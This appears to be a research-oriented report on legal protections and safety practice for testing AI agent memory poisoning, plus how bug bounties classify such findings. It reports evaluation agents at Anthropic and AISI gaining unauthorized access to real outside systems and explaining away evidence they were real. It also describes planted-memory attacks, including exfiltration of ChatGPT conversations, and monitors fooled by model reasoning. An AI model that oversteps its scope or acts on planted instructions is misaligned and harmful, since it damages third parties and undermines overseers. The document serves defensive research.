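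Researchers have proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, offer an appeal and reinstate wrongly suspended accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

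Critics of safe harbors worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court or company can examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure policy gets no protection. This answer is convincing for lawsuits but weaker for account blocks, because a company that relaxes its blocks gives someone access before it can judge their conduct. By the time it can, a planted memory may have misled another user.

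The authors recognize that companies would find it difficult to tell researchers from attackers, and they propose two solutions. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access keys they hand out, or suspensions could be independently reviewed afterward. Advance approval is better for memory tests, because a successful appeal comes too late for a researcher who needed to check a planted entry during the suspension.

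After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor, although the proposal still describes the wording as ambiguous. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, made the larger change.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026, to complement one it had introduced for traditional security research in 2022. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, an organization declares good-faith AI research to be authorized activity and makes three commitments:

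- It exempts the research, on a limited basis, from any terms of service or usage rules that would interfere with it.
- It will not take legal action against the researcher or report him, even if he bypassed technological measures that protect the AI system.
- If someone else takes legal action against him, it will make known that his research was in good faith, provided that he asks and it has the information.

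This text defines good-faith AI research as accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome." As in the Justice Department's definition, the researcher must design the work to avoid harm and use the results primarily for security or safety. The definition covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, and it omits the word "solely." A team that measures success rates for a paper therefore fits this definition more easily than it fits Anthropic's rule, which requires that testers' sole purpose be finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

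The statement also gives examples of conduct that may be in bad faith, such as withholding findings until someone pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data out of a system, and reverse engineering or duplicating an AI system to create a competing product. The last example should not apply to a researcher who builds a laboratory imitation of a commercial assistant to study its memory, because the researcher is not trying to create a competing product. HackerOne tells researchers to ask the organization first if they are unsure.

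The organization's promise covers only AI systems it owns or controls, and only research reported to it while its program is active. If the program closes before a planted memory entry takes effect, the researcher may not have complete results to report in time. The researcher can reduce this risk by reporting the successful write promptly and adding the later results to the report.

### Who decides whether the research was in good faith?

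Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 promises no legal action against researchers who "in our sole determination" make a good-faith effort to follow its rules. Longpre and colleagues criticized Anthropic and Meta for this kind of wording in 2024. Anthropic generally presumes good faith when a researcher follows the policy, but it still decides whether to protect a researcher it could sue.

HackerOne's guidance says that an organization should not decide the matter alone. If it and the researcher cannot agree, they should look to established practice, and the organization may not withdraw the protection retroactively. These principles are not in the statement that companies adopt, which also does not name anyone to settle a dispute.

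The difference would matter if an experiment went wrong. Suppose an agent copies a planted falsehood into a new record that misleads another user. Anthropic could conclude that the researcher had been careless and that its promise no longer applied. Under HackerOne's definition, he could argue that he had designed the test to avoid harm, even though harm occurred. His best evidence would be a plan, written before the test, that lists his precautions.

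The text helps researchers only if companies adopt it, and it is unclear which AI developers have. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but names no adopters, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. In the HackerOne record of Anthropic's policy, the fields for the AI safe harbor and the older safe harbor are both empty, so the empty AI field is weak evidence of whether Anthropic has adopted the text.

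HackerOne applies the older safe harbor to new programs by default, but a company has to select the AI safe harbor itself. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the maker of a testing tool, found the older one in only 171 (29%) of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account. The data is private, so nobody else can check the count. A researcher can tell whether a program has adopted the AI safe harbor by looking for its badge on the program's page.

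### How much is a voluntary promise worth?

A company's promise not to take legal action binds neither prosecutors nor anyone else who might sue. A public declaration that good-faith research is authorized can offer more protection, because liability under both the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act depends on authorization, which the owner of a system can give. Such a declaration rules out a lawsuit by the owner and also makes it harder for a prosecutor to prove an essential part of the offense. Anthropic promises no legal action but does not declare the research authorized, so its text offers less help against a prosecution.

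The objection is strongest for account access. HackerOne's text waives conflicting terms, which should remove one reason to suspend a researcher's account, but it contains no express promise to keep the account open or restore it.

| Source of protection | Prosecution | Civil claim | Loss of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice policy | Tells federal prosecutors to decline good-faith cases | No effect | No effect |
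| Anthropic's bounty policy | No declaration that the research is authorized | No legal action, if Anthropic finds good faith | No promise |
| HackerOne's AI text | Declares the research authorized; no report by the adopter | No legal action by the adopter | Waives conflicting terms; no express promise |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Declares the research authorized; no immunity from criminal law | No legal action by the company | Reasonable efforts not to penalize; appeal and reinstatement |

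Legislation could give researchers protection that a promise cannot, but American states have not used their new AI laws to do so. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills regulate large AI developers and create no offense for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced model.

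Disclose.io expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly, though it labels this as its own inference. Most of the bills require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. No ordinary memory test comes close to causing that much harm. But a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk has another reason to refuse any request that resembles an attack, and few of the bills give it a reason to check whether the user has permission. A model could therefore refuse to help a researcher write test documents. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond it, which excludes authorized tests, but it does not forbid developers from treating those tests as misuse.

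### A memory test that reaches someone else's email service

In the earlier email assistant example, suppose the operator has adopted HackerOne's text and the email provider has promised nothing. The researcher again sends the hostile message between his own two mailboxes.

The operator's safe harbor covers the test of the assistant but cannot cover the email service. The email provider could sue over a breach of its terms, although it would have trouble showing much harm. Prosecution is unlikely, because both mailboxes belong to the researcher and the Justice Department does not bring charges for a breach of terms alone. The most realistic danger is that the provider's filters detect the hostile message and the provider closes a mailbox. The researcher would then lose part of his evidence, so he should keep copies of the test messages elsewhere.

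He is in a worse position if he sends the message to a stranger whose assistant then stores it. He has not logged in to anything, and it is unclear whether he has "accessed" the stranger's account in the legal sense. Longpre and colleagues note that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated. Either way, he would have little claim to good faith, because he experimented on someone who had not agreed.

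An agent can also access data without authorization when the researcher didn't intend it to, for example by searching a colleague's mail with a login that someone forgot to remove. The Department of Justice gives access to other users' emails as an example of the conduct it wants to prosecute. A prosecutor would have to prove that the researcher knowingly accessed the mail. That would be difficult after one unexpected action by the agent, but much easier if the researcher had read the log and run the test again. The operator could confirm that the researcher had acted in good faith, but it could not excuse the access on behalf of the email provider or the colleague. The researcher should stop after the first incident, tell the operator, the email provider and the colleague, and get the provider's written permission before continuing.

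## What safety conditions should an experiment on agent memory meet?

The researcher should set up the experiment so that the agent cannot reach real systems or data, even if it does something unexpected. For example, a forgotten login can expose a colleague's mail only if the agent can reach the mailbox. The written scope of the test forbids such access, but that may not stop an agent acting on a false memory.

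### An isolated workspace

The harness, memory store and test documents should be in the same container or virtual machine, a walled-off part of a computer that the researcher can delete as a whole. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed planted memories through 310 cases set in office work, coding, science and daily life. They ran each case in its own container, which could reach only workspaces and services that the benchmark managed. All the people, targets and addresses were invented or under the team's control.

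The store should contain invented memories when the test begins. An empty store is just as safe, but results from Yang and colleagues suggest it makes attacks look stronger than they would be against an assistant with existing memories. Real mail with the names replaced is a poor substitute, because a reader can often recognize a correspondent from the events in a message.

The agent should have no real credentials. A harness that calls a commercial model needs a key, but a relay program outside the workspace can hold the key and forward requests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes keeping such keys out of the test environment among its practices for outside evaluators. A stolen key can be expensive even if it exposes no private data. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used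 up a substantial amount of credit. A researcher can limit the loss by creating a key for one experiment, giving it a low spending cap and canceling it on the last day.

The workspace should have no network access except through routes on a written list. For a test with a hosted model, the relay may be the only route listed. Before every run, the researcher should try to load an outside web page he controls from inside the workspace and confirm that the attempt fails, since an update or a changed setting can reopen a route.

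### How assumed boundaries failed in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that its agents had acted against real people or organizations. Both were testing how well agents attack computer systems, which is far more dangerous than a typical memory test, and had turned off safeguards that normally block such attacks.

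Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models worked in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither company knew. In the most serious case, the models reached several hundred rows of a company's real data. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real website. Memory researchers can avoid such a coincidence by using addresses that end in ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that no real site can have them.

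Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 runs, but the search missed some transcripts, and the company later found a fourth incident, from January. In July, Anthropic said that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed the prompt. In September, after a longer analysis, it corrected this explanation and concluded that the models had tended to explain away considerable evidence that the systems were real. A researcher therefore cannot count on an agent to notice that a boundary has failed, and should not take the agent's stated beliefs at face value.

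AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Some of these actions were directed at real people, but AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes. The sandboxes protected AISI's own systems, but they did not protect other people's systems from agents with open internet access. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed such an instruction.

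Both organizations have since changed their practices. Anthropic now requires a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. Prompts must set boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is building finer network controls. Both have added or are adding monitoring that can interrupt a run.

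Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. An initial scan by METR found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties in METR's evaluations. A released model that summarizes invented emails is unlikely to attack anyone. Anthropic does not apply its new practices to customers who use models with their safeguards in place.

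Memory researchers have a particular reason not to rely on instructions to the agent for safety. In a memory-poisoning test, they try to make an agent act against its user's wishes. If only a line in the prompt keeps the agent's messages inside the test mailbox, the planted memory may override that line and disable the experiment's only safety measure.

### Harmless markers and simulated tools

A marker is a harmless behavior that shows a planted memory has taken effect, such as signing a reply with an invented nickname. The agent should almost never do this without the planted memory, which the researcher can check by running the same sessions without it. If the marker appears in 10% of sessions with the planted memory and 4% of those without it, the memory raises the rate by only about 6 percentage points. Using a different nickname for each attempt also makes it easier to search for planted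 text left behind after the experiment.

Testing with harmless markers can overstate the danger, because a model may accept a harmless false memory but refuse a harmful one. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored well over half of the false memories about conversation but fewer than one in ten of those aimed at actions.

Researchers studying harmful actions can let an agent act but simulate the consequences. In one *MemSecBench* case, a planted memory made an agent share details of a home's locks, cameras and network with an after-sales group without asking the homeowner. The home was fictional, and the message went to a simulated gateway that recorded it. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as complete only if a record in the simulated service showed the consequence, since an agent may announce an action it never takes.

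The simulated tools must also work. AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. A test mailbox that rejects every message could likewise lead an assistant to try to deliver a message another way.

### Logs and the power to stop

For each session, the researcher should log what the agent wrote to memory, which entries it retrieved and which tools it called, rather than rely only on the agent's own report. Chen and colleagues compared copies of the memory store from before and after the writing stage, which also catches entries the agent never mentioned. The researcher should keep the logs outside the agent's workspace so the agent cannot edit them or read them as memories.

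Each attempt should start from the same clean copy of the workspace. In AISI's tests, one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. If this happens in a memory study, later attempts are not independent of earlier ones, and the success rate is hard to interpret.

Someone must be able to stop a run and must find out in time when it needs stopping. AISI's staff ended every run within about an hour of the first alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor designed for the evaluation itself. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A memory test can use a simpler rule, such as stopping if the agent addresses a message to anyone not on the list.

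A safety rule for these experiments should judge an agent's actions rather than its reasons for them. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards and found that they would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Closing the session does not fully stop an agent with memory. A separate memory manager may still be processing the conversation, and the agent may have scheduled tasks for later. The stop procedure should halt both, cancel the model key and save a copy of the memory store as evidence.

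The researcher should set limits on time and steps before the first run. Chen and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each stage of a case, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The researcher should also give the agent a way to end the task on its own. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

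A stopping rule affects the result as well as safety. Suppose that an attack works 20% of the time, and that a researcher stops at the first success and reports one success divided by the number of attempts. If p is the true rate, the average reported rate is:

−p ln(p) / (1 − p) = 0.2 × 1.609 / 0.8 = 0.40, or 40%

That is twice the true rate. Stopping at the first success is a good way to prove that a weakness exists, but a researcher who wants to measure a rate should fix the number of attempts in advance. The researcher should also report attempts that ended in a safety stop separately instead of counting them as failed attacks.

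### Why deleting the planted entry is not enough

Some memory systems do not fully delete an entry on request. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agent memory in which deletion, by default, hides an entry and keeps it for later audits. Munirathinam also notes that the memory program Cognee does not reveal the internal identifiers an outside program would need to delete a single record.

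Other systems keep information derived from an entry in several places. In the setups that Chen and colleagues tested, OpenClaw stores memories in text files and builds a separate search index from them. Hermes, another agent harness, loads its memories when a session starts, so deleting one takes effect only in the next session. The memory system A-MEM can change the links and descriptions of neighboring entries when it adds a new one.

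Later sessions make the problem worse, because what the agent writes depends on what the store already contains. A planted entry that is present from the first session to the tenth may influence anything written in between, and deleting it at the end leaves those later entries in place.

### How well agents repair their own memories

*MemSecBench* measures how often an agent can clean up after a planted memory. Chen and colleagues combined two harnesses, four memory systems and three models into 24 configurations and ran all 310 cases on each. On average, the malicious memory persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the attack produced its intended consequence in 50.3%.

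For the repair test, the researchers restored a copy of each successfully poisoned store and gave the agent a neutral request. It was to compare its memory with trusted files, delete or correct only what was unsafe, and leave the rest alone. A repair succeeded if the planted rule no longer had any force and every genuine memory on the researchers' list survived. This happened in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. The other outcomes follow from the published averages, the last of them by subtraction:

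| | All required genuine memories kept | Some genuine memory lost |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rule removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Planted rule still active | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The planted rule survived in 13.7% of poisoned cases. In most failed repairs, the agent removed the rule but also lost genuine content. Results varied greatly between configurations. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, agents repaired 93.3% of the poisoned stores under OpenClaw and 24.0% under Hermes.

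Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, so small differences may be due to chance. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three language models tested. It agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of 500 sampled records.

It is unclear whether a researcher would repair the memory store better or worse than these agents did. The researcher knows what he planted, whereas the agents had to find it. But the agents started from the store as it was just after the planting, before later sessions could spread the falsehood, so a researcher who cleans up after three weeks of sessions has more to find.

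### Restore the store or destroy it

An ordinary user needs selective repair because he wants to keep his real memories. A researcher who filled the store with invented ones has nothing to lose. He can replace the whole store with a snapshot from before the planting, which removes the planted entry and everything derived from it, including traces he never found. The rule is therefore to **restore the store from a clean snapshot after each attempt and destroy it after the last one.**

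The snapshot has to include everything the agent can read in a later session, such as search indexes, histories, links, saved skills and working files. The A-MEM snapshots in *MemSecBench*, for example, leave out the workspace, so restoring one would not remove a note the agent had saved there as a file. After restoring a store, the researcher should check that it matches the original. For one memory system, Chen and colleagues compared checksums (short codes computed from the files), the number of records and the memories visible through the program.

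Users of hosted assistants usually cannot restore a snapshot. A researcher testing such an assistant should open a new account, use it only for the test and have the operator delete the whole account afterward. The researcher should also ask whether the operator's backups could restore the planted entry.

If the store holds memories that someone needs, the operator should run the test on a copy. Selective repair is a last resort for when a planted entry has reached a real store, and it is easier if the system records where each memory came from. Munirathinam found that such records helped recovery more than any other feature of his format, although he tested this on his own benchmark.

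### Checking the cleanup and telling people

After cleaning up, the researcher should check that the planted memory is gone by opening a new session and making a request on the same subject. An unrelated request is a weak test because a memory manager would seldom retrieve the planted memory for it, even if the memory were still there.

A surviving entry can go undetected even when the test requests are related to it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' GPT-5.5 example, a stored false memory influenced the answer to about 58% of related requests. If the sessions were independent, three in a row would show no influence about 7% of the time (0.42³) with the entry still there. The researcher should therefore also search the store directly for the marker, or ask the operator to do so if he cannot inspect a hosted store.

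Before the test, researchers should plan how they will notify people and list a contact for every system the agent might reach by mistake. The notice should include the planted text, the dates and accounts involved, and instructions for finding and removing any traces. Researchers should not wait for complaints, because affected organizations may not notice an intrusion. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. AISI worked with GitHub, the software-sharing site where much of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

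### Are sandboxes too unrealistic?

Results from a contained test may not hold for the real product. The same model can store nearly every planted memory in one harness and almost none in another, so a small error in copying the product could change the result completely. The company may also run filters that outsiders don't know about. Realism is therefore a legitimate aim, and it was AISI's reason for allowing internet access.

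However, memory research can often be realistic without running on live systems. Chen and colleagues ran real harnesses, memory programs and models, and simulated only the people and services around them. An agent that reads a saved copy of a web page receives the same text as it would from the live page. A sandbox's main limitation is that it cannot show how a company's unpublished configuration behaves, but researchers can examine that in a short live test after working out everything else in isolation.

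Anthropic takes a similar view of internet access. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs it, the company works with the evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. Applied to memory tests, this suggests a path in which each step makes one more thing real and adds a condition to the earlier ones:

| Step | What becomes real | Extra condition |
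|---|---|---|
| 1. Local simulation | The harness, the memory program and a local model | The researcher has restored a clean snapshot and checked it |
| 2. Hosted model | The model provider's service | The provider permits the test; the relay is the only network route |
| 3. Operator's isolated copy | The company's own configuration | The operator confirms that no customer shares the store and that it can destroy the store |
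| 4. Live product, researcher's accounts only | The public service and its connections | The monitor has stopped a harmless practice breach; someone is on duty during later sessions |
| 5. Volunteers | People who use the agent | An ethics board has approved the study; the volunteers have consented |

Researchers should move up a step only to answer a question they cannot answer at the current one. Many studies can stop at the second step. If an operator will not provide an isolated copy, researchers may have to skip from the second step to the fourth, where they should make very few attempts and use only harmless markers. After a safety stop, they should return to the previous step and stay there until they understand the cause.

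### Personal data and ethics boards

Using only invented data avoids most privacy questions. EU data-protection law covers any information about an identifiable living person, including records in which a code replaces the name. A researcher who connects his own inbox to a test agent therefore handles his correspondents' data too. If the agent uses a hosted model, he also sends their messages to another company.

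If an experiment must use real data, the researcher should collect as little as possible, establish a legal basis for using it, set a deletion date and plan for leaks. Under EU law, the organization responsible for the data must generally notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Universities usually have a data-protection officer who can advise on these requirements before the test.

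Ethics boards review research on people, so most tests with invented users do not need their review. In the United States, the federal Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support, and many universities apply similar requirements to other research. The rule covers studies in which researchers obtain information about living people by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings, and studies that use identifiable private information. Planting a false memory in a volunteer's assistant and recording how the volunteer responds would normally qualify. So would studying real users' stored memories, even if the researcher never speaks to the users.

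Some cases are less clear, such as when a researcher tests an agent on his own inbox. He should ask the board or its office before collecting any data, since boards generally do not approve studies retroactively.

Studies with volunteers may also require deception, because a person who knows exactly which memory is false will react differently. A board may allow researchers to withhold that detail if the volunteers agree beforehand that they may be misled and the researchers tell them the truth afterwards. The false memory should concern something trivial, and the study should use an assistant that the volunteers do not use for their own affairs. An independent researcher who has no board to ask can stay at the steps that involve no other people, or work with a university whose board can review the study.

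## Which memory weaknesses do developers accept as vulnerabilities?

Suppose that, in a contained test, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page about hotels, and the page falsely claims that this user always books with one chain. The assistant stores the claim as a preference and recommends that chain a week later. Many developers would not call this a vulnerability, even though the test succeeded.

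Their usual reason is that a report counts only if it shows that someone got past a limit the system should enforce, such as a login, a tool permission or a sandbox. The assistant in this example had permission to read the page, write memories and give advice, so nobody got past a limit. If the page had made the assistant use a tool that its owner had switched off, the report would count.

### OpenClaw's rules

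OpenClaw, the open-source agent software used in several experiments described earlier, has the clearest version of the boundary test. People run it on their own computers, where it can execute commands, read files and send messages. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that people who share an installation trust each other. It lists common findings that the project closes without action, including "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass."

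In February 2026, OpenClaw's exclusion covered all prompt injection attacks. Under the current wording, a report that starts with an injection can be valid if the attack then gets past a boundary.

A separate exclusion covers memory, which OpenClaw keeps in plain text files in the agent's working folder. An edit to the project's security policy, preserved in an unofficial copy as OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify workspace memory trust boundary*, classifies these files as trusted local state. For example, a report is out of scope if it describes an attacker writing malicious content into a memory file and the agent's memory search then returning it. The reasoning is that anyone who can edit those files has already crossed the trust boundary, which is convincing when the intruder is already on the machine.

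That rule does not settle the hotel case, because the author of the web page cannot edit files on the user's computer and only supplies the text that the agent writes. OpenClaw would therefore have to rely on its exclusion for prompt injection alone. A researcher who reports such a finding should state at the top that the attacker had no access to the files, or a maintainer may close the report under the wrong rule.

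OpenClaw also rejects vulnerability claims that assume users sharing an installation are hostile to each other. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the installation. If one colleague plants a memory that misleads another, the project doesn't treat this as a vulnerability because it doesn't support sharing an installation between hostile users. The same attack would be among the most serious findings on a hosted service whose customers share a memory bank.

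### The boundary inside OpenClaw's memory

OpenClaw's newer documentation makes the hotel case harder to dismiss. *Memory architecture* calls memory poisoning a recognized class of attack and states, "The write path is the security boundary." Scanning cannot reliably detect false facts, so the software restricts what a stored entry can do based on its origin. It labels each indexed entry as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. The model cannot change these labels by writing text, so content from a web page does not get the owner label by claiming to speak for the owner.

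In the hotel case, the design should work as follows:

1. The web tool declares that its result came from the network. The software then treats everything the assistant writes as untrusted until the user's next message.
2. The summary, including the false preference, goes into a daily note. The agent can search its daily notes but does not load them when a session starts.
3. A scheduled background process, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, selects entries for the small files that the agent does load at the start. It drops untrusted entries before any model sees them, however often the agent has recalled them.
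4. If a later search finds the note, the agent receives it with a warning that its source is untrusted.

Even if all four steps work and the assistant stores the false preference, the researcher has not found a vulnerability. He has a much stronger case if the preference reaches the files that the agent loads automatically. An earlier guide from OpenClaw requires a report to show a bypass of a login, policy, sandbox, approval "or another documented boundary," and the project has now documented this boundary. Neither guide confirms that a failure of the labels would count, so the researcher should quote both.

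A researcher should also check the gaps that OpenClaw already admits, because it will probably not accept a report that merely rediscovers one. Tools trigger the untrusted label only if they declare that their results come from the network, and tools that read local files do not trigger it. OpenClaw's *Provenance* adds that the restrictions do not stop a tool with sufficient access from writing to the memory files directly.

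Because of the first gap, researchers who test an agent on a saved copy of a web page need to have the agent fetch the copy through its web tool. If the agent opens it as a local file, the text doesn't get the untrusted label, and the test makes OpenClaw look weaker than it is.

The labels can also keep genuine notes out of long-term memory. Before shortening a conversation that has grown too long, the software saves notes to a file, and the whole file takes the label of its least trusted content. A hostile page that cannot plant a false memory might therefore still block genuine ones. OpenClaw describes this loss as intentional, so a vulnerability report about it would probably fail.

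### Injection reports that OpenClaw accepted

Advisories, or public notices of security flaws, show how OpenClaw applies its rules in practice. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026. About half concerned the gateway, the program that connects OpenClaw's other parts (121), or the adapters for messaging services (119). Only 11, or 2.3%, concerned the text in the model's context. In the paper's February snapshot of 190 advisories, the figure was 5, or 2.6%.

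These low figures are weak evidence that memory weaknesses are rare. A report that maintainers close as out of scope does not normally become an advisory, so the exclusions lower the count.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe four accepted vulnerabilities in which outside text reached the model through a route that OpenClaw's developers had treated as a source of harmless information. In one, OpenClaw added details of a Slack channel to the system prompt. In another, it displayed the names of linked resources as agent memory.

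The case closest to memory poisoning involved messages between agents. When one agent sent a message into another agent's session, OpenClaw stored it as if the user had typed it, and the memory software could save it as the user's own words. Anyone who influenced the first agent could therefore give the second one instructions that appeared to come from the user. OpenClaw accepted this mislabeling as a vulnerability, although the attacker did not need to bypass a login. Researchers object to the same problem when an agent saves text from a web page as a user preference. The fix records where each message came from, and the memory software now skips messages from other sessions.

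Another accepted report describes an injection that clearly passes the boundary test. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) explains how a manipulated model could change protected settings, including some for memory, and how those changes could survive a restart. OpenClaw's guard against this relied on an outdated list of forbidden settings, which the project replaced with a short list of permitted ones. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity and states that the model "is not a trusted principal," meaning the software should not assume the model is acting on the owner's behalf.

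That principle also applies to memory. If OpenClaw does not trust the model to change settings, it has little reason to trust it to decide unsupervised that a stranger's claim is the user's preference. The two cases differ because OpenClaw had promised to protect the settings but not the memory.

### What the large developers accept

Anthropic's security bounty excludes problems with model content and responses, which go to a separate address. A bug that loads one customer's memories into another's account would belong in the bounty. The hotel preference is harder to classify because the memory code may have worked as intended. The researcher could describe it as a flaw in how the product records sources, but Anthropic would probably treat it as a problem with the model's response.

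OpenAI divides reports between two programs. Its security bounty covers access beyond a user's permissions, which is the boundary test. The newer Safety Bug Bounty also accepts some reports that do not meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability. A report of a hijacked agent must meet that program's 50% reproducibility requirement and show a harmful action or a leak of the user's sensitive information. Staff from both programs review submissions and can move a report from one to the other.

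The program therefore requires a report to show harm rather than a broken boundary. Biased hotel advice would probably not qualify, since no harmful action follows. An agent that later sends the user's passport details to a fake hotel could qualify, even if the user had allowed the agent to make bookings.

The 50% threshold is hard for memory attacks to meet because the success rates of the three stages multiply. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in 51.2% of attempts (0.8³), just above the threshold. If each stage succeeds 75% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in only 42.2% of attempts, so the report does not qualify.

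Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt, because OpenAI's announcement does not define it. The action memories that Pulipaka and colleagues planted on GPT-5.5 succeeded for 65% of related requests and 2% of unrelated ones, or 33.5% overall if a test includes equal numbers of both. The same attack can therefore pass or fail depending on which requests the researchers include. They should report the two rates separately and explain which one they think a real victim would face.

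As of 2025, Microsoft's severity guide for AI flaws rated prompt injections by their effect on security. Microsoft gave serious ratings to attacks that took another user's data or performed privileged actions on that user's behalf. It did not reward injections that affected only the attacker. A researcher therefore needs to show that the attack affects a separate victim, and can do so safely with a second account of their own.

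Google comes closest to accepting the hotel case as a vulnerability. Its bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks and content problems but included hidden, persistent manipulation of the context in which another person's AI product works, which describes a planted memory quite well. Harmful actions and data leaks fell into separate categories with higher rewards.

### Rehberger's finding in ChatGPT

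In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that documents, images and web pages could plant false memories in ChatGPT, such as that the user was 102 years old. OpenAI closed the report and classified the behavior as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger then built a stronger demonstration, in which a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's conversations, including those in later sessions, to a server he controlled. In September 2024 OpenAI released a fix that blocked this way of sending data out, for which there was a specific technical remedy. Rehberger found that untrusted content could still write memories after the fix.

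That history is one reason to welcome the Safety Bug Bounty, a separate program that accepts reports of hijacked agents. But the program would probably still exclude his original finding, a false memory with no further consequence.

### One web page under five policies

The table applies each policy to two versions of the hotel case. In the first, the planted preference changes only the assistant's advice. In the second, it makes the agent send the user's passport details to a fake hotel. The answers are interpretations of the rules, so a company's staff could decide differently.

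| Program | Changed advice only | Leaked passport details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No, unless the false preference gets past the memory labels | No, unless the attack bypasses a documented boundary |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Probably not; send it to the address for model content | Unclear; stronger if the memory code or an access control failed |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Probably not, because no harmful action follows | Yes, if reproducible at least 50% of the time |
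| Microsoft | Probably not, without an effect on security | Yes, if the victim is someone other than the attacker |
| Google | Probably yes, as hidden and persistent manipulation | Yes, as a data leak |

OpenClaw and OpenAI disagree most sharply about the leak. OpenClaw does not accept a harmful result as a vulnerability if the agent stayed within its permissions, while OpenAI's program requires harm but not a broken boundary. A researcher should therefore tell OpenClaw's maintainers which limit failed, and give OpenAI's reviewers the harmful result and its success rate. A "no" in the table means that the program would not accept the finding, but the researcher may still have a duty to tell the developer.

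### Is the write itself a bypass?

Developers have good reasons for the boundary test. A language model can accept a false statement phrased in countless ways, and no programmer can correct each one. For reports outside its listed categories, OpenAI looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps," which a general tendency to accept false statements does not offer. OpenClaw explains most failures of its agents as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It advises owners to assume that attackers can manipulate the model and to limit what it can reach. Owners who do this are better protected than those who wait for a patch against a particular false claim.

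The number of reports is also a problem, especially for small projects. Suwansathit and colleagues count 150 new advisories for OpenClaw between February 17 and 28, 2026, while maintainers were still merging fixes for the previous wave. At the time, the project had no bug bounty and no budget to pay for reports. If it had also accepted every report of text that could fool a model, its maintainers would have had less time for flaws that let strangers run commands on people's computers.

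Researchers reply that turning untrusted text into trusted memory is itself a bypass. Once the hotel claim is saved, the assistant treats a stranger's statement as the user's own wish, although the user never approved the change. Web security has long treated a similar problem as a flaw. If a website stores a visitor's comment that later runs as code in other people's browsers, the site's owner has to fix it, even though posting comments is allowed.

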